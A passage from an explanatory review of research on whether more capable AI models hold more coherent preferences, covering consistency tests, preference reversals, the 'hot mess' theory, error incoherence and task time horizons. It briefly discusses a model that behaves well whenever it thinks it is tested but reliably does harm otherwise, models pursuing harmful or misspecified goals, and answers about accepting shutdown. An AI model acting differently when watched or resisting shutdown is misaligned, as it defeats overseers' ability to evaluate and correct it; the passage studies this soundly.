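Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of disease is 10 percent, the expected penalties for diagnosing, ruling out and deferring are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, so ruling the disease out is best. At 30 percent they are 0.7, 1.2 and 0.5, so deferring is best. At 60 percent they are 0.4, 2.4 and 0.5, so diagnosing is best. Yamin and colleagues estimated which penalties best explained each model's decisions, then counted how often the model made the choice implied by those penalties and its own probabilities.

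GPT-5 was consistent in 82.2 percent of cases with minimal reasoning and 74.6 percent with high reasoning, so more reasoning didn't make it more consistent. DeepSeek-R1 was consistent in 73.1 percent of cases and Llama 4 Scout in 61.3 percent. But some models deferred almost every time, which is easy to explain with a very low penalty for deferring, so a model can score well without weighing its options.

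Consistency rose sharply when the researchers put the model's own probability estimate into the prompt. GPT-5 with high reasoning reached 100 percent, DeepSeek-R1 94.5 percent, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning 86.9 percent and Llama 85 percent. Some of the original inconsistency probably came from errors in calculating or using a probability. But the prompt also seemed to change the models' preferences, because they now acted as if deferring were less desirable. An agent with fixed preferences wouldn't value deferring differently after being shown its own estimate.

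The models also described their preferences badly. When the researchers asked the models what costs they would use, the answers matched 24 to 60 percent of the models' decisions.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that newer models answer more consistently when the format of a bet changes, and that they are also more risk-neutral, meaning that they choose whichever option has the higher average payoff. It suggests that this is because models calculate the average whenever the format makes this easy, for instance when they see both options together or can reason first. The calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded, so a model that relies on it will look like an expected-utility maximizer on these bets, although it may have no settled preferences about anything else.

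Models can be very inconsistent when calculating average payoffs doesn't settle which option is better. Four of them, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, have shown the same preference reversals as people. The test used 28 pairs of gambles, each with a safer gamble for a small prize and a riskier one for a large prize (for example, an 80% chance of €10 and a 25% chance of €32). In many pairs, the two gambles had nearly the same average payoff. In one session a model chose between the gambles, and in separate sessions it set a selling price for each. The models often chose the safer gamble but set a higher price for the riskier one.

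On average, choices and prices disagreed 48.4 percent of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 percent at the highest. Some of this disagreement is due to chance, because each answer came from a separate session. Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble in 70 percent of sessions but prices it higher in 40 percent. If we pair the answers at random, they disagree 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54 percent of the time. At least 70 − 40 = 30 percent must disagree however we pair them.

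More reasoning reduced this unavoidable part of the disagreement, which can't be random, by only about a fifth, from 34.2 to 27.1 percent. It reduced the rest, which could be random, by about three-quarters, from 14.2 to 3.6 percent. The same would happen to a person who became more precise without settling a conflict between wanting a good chance of winning and wanting a large prize.

### Why the studies disagree

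Part of the disagreement comes from how each study counts. A triple has only three choices, and some mistakes in it merely swap two neighboring options without creating a cycle. A ladder curve has six upward steps and fails if any of them reverses. If each step held independently with probability q, a curve would pass with probability q⁶. A pass rate of 59.5 percent then corresponds to

q = 0.595^(1/6) ≈ 0.917

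or about one reversal in every 12 steps. This is still worse than a cycle rate below 1 percent, but much less alarming than a failure rate of 40 percent.

The tests also differ in how close their options are in value. Mazeika and colleagues' list includes outcomes from trivial gifts to major world events, and Wang and colleagues' questions include some that models strongly favor and others they avoid. When options are far apart, even a fairly noisy model's choices rarely form a cycle. Ladders are designed to place similar options next to each other, so they detect smaller errors.

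An easy test can also hide differences between models because nearly all of them do well. Buchanan and Foster's models obeyed transitivity in 95.7 to 100 percent of cases, and Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, scored as high as OpenAI's best. Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities predicted 93.6 percent of the choices of a small, 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and 95.6 percent of those of Qwen3.6-Plus. Scores this high leave little room for improvement, so the lack of a trend on such tests is weak evidence about whether more capable models are more coherent on harder choices.

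The studies also cover different ranges of capability. Mazeika and colleagues included models as small as half a billion parameters, which may struggle to follow the question at all. Wang and colleagues' least capable model was already a usable chatbot, and Ajayi and colleagues drew their conclusion about size mainly from three versions of GPT-5.4. If coherence rises steeply among very weak models and then levels off, all three groups could be right. The children in Harbaugh and colleagues' experiment followed that pattern.

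Finally, a model can be consistent within one question format but inconsistent across formats. Counting cycles measures only consistency within a format. The price-setting and medical experiments compare answers across formats, and in them even strong models often contradict themselves. People do too, as the supermarket customers showed. Greater capability has helped least clearly in these comparisons, yet they are more relevant to the argument about AI risk, because that argument concerns agents that pursue the same aims in many situations.

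### Comparing models with people

The correlations across models are much stronger than those across people. Wang and colleagues' correlation of −0.67 means that capability and the cycle rate share about 45 percent of their variation, while ability and consistency in people share about 1 to 5 percent. Random error explains some of this difference. It weakens the human correlations more because many people answered only one list of ten choices, while a model's cycle rate comes from 2,400 triples. The models may also differ more from one another than adults do, but no common scale exists to check this.

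However, the human studies had hundreds or thousands of participants, while Wang and colleagues had 20 models. If those models were independent, a correlation of −0.67 would be compatible with a true value between about −0.86 and −0.32. But they aren't independent, since four come from OpenAI, four from Anthropic and three from Google, and models from one company often share training data and methods. If the 20 models carry only as much information as ten independent ones, one for each company, the range widens to between −0.91 and −0.07.

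More capable models also differ from less capable ones in many other ways. The six least capable models answered without reasoning, while the six most capable could all reason first. The cycle rate correlated as strongly with a model's release date (−0.69) as with its capability. Newer models have had more training of every kind, including training to follow instructions and give steady answers, and any of this could reduce cycles. Economists can control for schooling when they compare thousands of people, but 20 models are too few to separate these influences.

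Unlike in experiments on people, researchers can change one thing about a model and leave the rest alone. The clearest example is turning reasoning on, which made the GPT-5.4 models much more consistent on ladders and reduced preference reversals in all four models tested, but made GLM-4.5 less consistent on ladders and GPT-5 less consistent in medical decisions. Reasoning is only one part of capability, so these results don't settle how the other parts affect coherence. They do suggest that the large correlation across models combines several effects, some of which raise coherence in some cases and lower it in others.

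Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ajayi and colleagues tested a model released since September 2026, and the most capable ones they used, such as GPT-5.4, are no longer the strongest available. Applying their results even to today's best models means extending a trend beyond the data, as does applying the human results to machines.

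## Do the errors of more capable systems become more random?

Sohl-Dickstein suspects that smarter agents are less coherent, and he calls this the "hot mess theory of intelligence". In 2023 he tested it with a small survey.

Sohl-Dickstein recruited researchers he knew from neuroscience and machine learning, and didn't tell them his hypothesis. Four people listed a total of 60 entities, with one person each covering machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organizations. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six different people ranked them by coherence. The instructions described coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behavior, how well the behavior fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself.

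One group rated the intelligence of living creatures, organizations and machine-learning models, and another group rated their coherence. In each category, the entries rated more intelligent tended to be rated less coherent. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question about coherence differently.

Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and warns that it collects the opinions of a few people with similar backgrounds. He adds that the trend could break down if very intelligent agents use their intelligence to become more consistent. Raters may also fail to understand clever animals. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone, but people can explain less of what it does.

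Critics consider that last problem the most serious, because a system with complicated aims can look incoherent to an observer. A thermostat turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it, so one simple goal describes everything it does. A parent might leave work early on Tuesday, stay late on Wednesday and turn down a promotion on Friday. The same fixed weighting of money, career and children could produce all three choices, but they would look inconsistent to an observer who didn't know the weights.

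The pattern among organizations could also have come from how people made the lists. Suppose half of all organizations are clever, half are disciplined, and the two qualities are unrelated. If an organization becomes well known only when it has at least one of them, every well-known organization that isn't clever must be disciplined, while only half of the clever ones are. Cleverness and discipline would then be negatively correlated in a list of well-known organizations. This selection effect is less likely to explain the result for animals, but experiments on animals' actual choices show no consistent trend in either direction.

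Even if the survey is right, a less coherent agent can still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If total capability doubles from 10 to 20 while the coherent share falls from 50 to 40 percent, effective capability rises from 5 to 8. Critics point out that developers select for effective capability when they train models to do useful work. They also note that an agent no more coherent than a human could do great harm.

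### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein and several colleagues later replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how much the answers scatter around their own average. The researchers then defined error incoherence as the share of the error that comes from scatter:

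error incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 100, and an older model answers 88 half the time and 96 the other half. Its average is 92, so its squared bias is 8² = 64. Each answer is 4 away from the average, so the variance is 16 and the total error is 80. A newer model answers 98 or 104 equally often. Its average is 101, its squared bias is 1, its variance is 9 and its total error is 10. The newer model is much more accurate and its answers scatter less, but its error incoherence is 90 percent, compared with 20 percent for the older one.

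When each test is scored only as a pass or a fail, error incoherence over a set of tests is the chance that a fresh attempt would pass a test that a previous attempt failed. If a model passes a single test with probability p and each failure counts as an error of 1, the average error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is p. When it is low, the model keeps failing the same tests, so trying again rarely helps.

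### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, usually at least 30 times per question. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, fixing real software, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. For multiple-choice questions, the main analysis used a version of the formula based on the logarithms of probabilities, but squared errors gave similar results.

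The clearest finding is that errors were more incoherent on questions a model reasoned about for longer, and this held for every model and type of task. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this pattern. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more scattered. The same was true of software repairs in which a model took more actions than usual.

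This comparison holds difficulty fixed, but it doesn't establish that long reasoning causes scattered errors. A model may reason longer on some attempts because it is already having difficulty or hasn't settled on one of two answers. Results from giving models a larger reasoning budget support this explanation. Accuracy improved, and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think models with a larger budget may be better at going back and correcting mistakes.

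Combining several attempts reduced variance much more. Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n and doesn't change the bias. If the newer model in the example averaged nine answers, its variance would fall from 9 to 1, its total error from 10 to 2, and its error incoherence from 90 to 50 percent. Variance fell as expected when the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini. An agent that sends emails or moves money usually can't average several attempts, because it can't undo the first one and start again.

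### Larger models

Model size had a less consistent effect. Hägele and colleagues sorted general-knowledge questions into five difficulty groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the models grew, error incoherence fell on the easiest questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, although the researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar split, but critics note that Gemma's error incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups. Meta's Llama 3 models didn't show a rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

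Ordinary learning could produce both trends. If a small model always gives the same wrong answer to a hard question, its error incoherence is 0. If a larger model answers correctly half the time and gives that same wrong answer otherwise, its error is half as large, but its error incoherence is 50 percent. On a set of ten easier questions, a small model that answers nine correctly 80 percent of the time and always misses the tenth has an error incoherence of 51 percent. For a larger model that answers the nine correctly 98 percent of the time and still always misses the tenth, the figure is 15 percent. In both cases the larger model has simply learned more. A rise in error incoherence on hard questions may therefore be a stage between never knowing an answer and always knowing it.

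The random share of error rose most clearly with model size in an artificial task. The researchers wrote a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function, and trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate its steps. Each model then took 2,048 steps using its own predictions. Larger models finished closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so more of their remaining error was random.

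Hägele and colleagues infer that models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. Critics reply that the small models' bias reflected a lack of skill. After a certain number of steps, a small model could no longer follow the path and got stuck. Getting stuck far from the target produces a large bias, but it isn't evidence that the model was aiming for a different target. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about whether a capable model would pursue the wrong goal.

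These models date from 2025 or earlier. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task five times, on one benchmark of general research tasks and another of simulated customer service. If a model succeeds on a task in a share p of attempts, its consistency on that task is

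(2p − 1)²

A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Four successes in five attempts give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04.

Consistency remained low across all the models, and the newest ones didn't reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem, so their attempts differ more. The models tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order.

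This consistency score depends on the total amount of scatter, unlike error incoherence, which depends on scatter's share of the error. Consistency can still fall as a model improves. It drops from 0.64 to 0 as the success rate rises from 10 to 50 percent, then returns to 0.64 at 90 percent. Low consistency on difficult tasks is therefore partly what we would expect from models that have only begun to solve them. But it is a real problem for anyone who depends on the result, and two years of rising accuracy have not removed it.

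### Does scattered error mean incoherent goals?

When *The Hot Mess of AI* first appeared, critics objected to the word "incoherence". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfect, but it scores close to the maximum for incoherence because nearly all of its error is variance. A broken program that prints the same wrong answer to every question has no variance, so it scores as perfectly coherent. Some skills also require variation. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses moves at random because an opponent could exploit any pattern.

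Hägele and colleagues narrowed their wording in response. The earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* concluded that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. The revised abstract applies this only to the models' failures, calls the measure error incoherence, and describes its relationship with model intelligence as "inconsistent". The researchers still predict that advanced AI will cause something like industrial accidents more often than it will consistently pursue a goal nobody intended.

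One argument for measuring how much of a model's error is random is that this describes what its failures will look like, as distinct from how often they happen. Developers work hard to reduce total error but do little to directly change how much of it is random. If the remaining errors are mostly random, a model that does something harmful on one attempt will probably do something different on the next. That would make it harder for many copies of a model to work toward the same bad outcome over a long period.

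This is a reasonable defense of the measure as a description of failures, but scattered results don't show that a system's goals are incoherent. Suppose a travel assistant is asked to find a cheap, convenient flight. On one attempt it considers only price and books a journey with three changes, and on another it considers only comfort and books first class. The results vary greatly, so the assistant has high error incoherence, but it pursued a single aim throughout each attempt. To detect incoherence within an attempt, researchers would have to check whether the assistant's actions all served the same aim.

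The measure can also miss a consistent goal. If a model behaves well whenever it thinks someone is testing it, its test errors will be ordinary mistakes, and most of them might be scatter. Its error incoherence could be high even though it would reliably do something harmful in other circumstances. The researchers correctly point out that such harm would count as bias if they observed it, but it wouldn't occur during the tests.

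Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit. Their tasks have well-defined correct answers, and they believe the training objectives were close to what people wanted. Where developers reward the wrong thing, better training could make bias dominate. For example, a company might want a chatbot to help its users but reward it for the length of their conversations. As the chatbot gets better at prolonging conversations, its behavior becomes more consistent but moves further from what the company wanted. The researchers therefore recommend more work on badly chosen training objectives.

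### Models that finish longer tasks

If scatter accumulates over a long series of actions, models should struggle to complete long tasks. Yet the length of task they can complete is growing quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this length with a time horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR rates a task by how long a human expert would take, and a model's horizon is the length at which it succeeds about half the time.

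In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The exact lengths are uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, warned in March against taking an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, because its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 27 hours into about 12 or 62. The growth is less uncertain than the lengths, since the doubling time changed by less than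 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

We can translate these horizons into a rough error rate. Suppose a model has a constant chance of ruining the task during each hour's worth of human work. With a one-hour horizon, that chance is 50 percent. With a 27-hour horizon, the model must get through each hour with probability

0.5^(1/27) ≈ 0.975

so the chance of ruining the task is about 2.5 percent per hour. Real tasks don't have such an even risk, but the calculation shows how far the rate of fatal mistakes must have fallen. Models either make fewer such mistakes or recover from more of them.

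This is strong evidence against the broadest version of the hot mess theory. If more capable models increasingly undermined themselves overall, they shouldn't be able to finish longer and longer projects. But it doesn't conflict with Hägele and colleagues' results, because a time horizon doesn't distinguish random failures from consistent ones. For example, a model with an even chance of completing every 27-hour task has the same 27-hour horizon as a model that always completes half of those tasks and never completes the others, but the first has an error incoherence of 50 percent and the second has an error incoherence of 0.

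Completing a long task shows that a model can keep pursuing an assigned aim through many decisions. If someone gave it a harmful aim, or training had left it with one, the same ability would help it pursue that aim. That ability is closer to what people fear from AI than a perfect score on a price list, which anyone can get in a few minutes.

Completing a task shows much less about a model's own preferences than about its persistence and skill, because the instructions supply the goal and a test at the end determines whether the model reached it. A model could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A and still finish a programming project that never requires it to choose among them. It could also make different trade-offs in the next project, since each task begins with new instructions.

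The evidence for sustained pursuit of a goal is also strongest where a computer can check the result. METR's latest tests included more open-ended work, such as designing new evaluations for AI systems. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures may come from poor judgment rather than losing track of the goal, but they mean a 27-hour horizon on programming tasks doesn't necessarily extend to a 27-hour project with a vague objective.

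### Do these results contradict the human correlation?

The human studies count contradictions among choices that mostly have no correct answer, and they find that more able people contradict themselves somewhat less. None of this work on AI systems tested people's choices, so it can't contradict that finding directly. It could still count against extending the human trend to machines if it showed that more capable models choose less consistently.

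The survey comes closest in subject, because its raters judged whether an entity's whole behavior serves one set of goals. But they gave only their impressions, and they didn't agree on what they were judging. A small correlation based on thousands of people's actual choices is better evidence about people than these rankings are about any of the entities ranked.

Hägele and colleagues measured the share of error that came from inconsistency, while the human studies measured the amount of inconsistency. In the example with the correct answer of 100, the newer model's variance fell from 16 to 9, but its error incoherence rose from 20 to 90 percent. A researcher who measured only variance would call the newer model more consistent. Andersson and colleagues found less noise in the choices of more able Danes, but we can't tell from this how much of their remaining error is noise. More able people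 could make fewer random mistakes in total even if randomness accounted for a larger share of the mistakes they still made.

Rabanser and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with a simple extension of the human trend, because they concern total scatter, and larger models often had no less of it. But consistent failure counts in a model's favor on their score, which measures whether success repeats, not whether preferences fit together. A model could succeed unpredictably at booking flights and still have a stable ranking of destinations.
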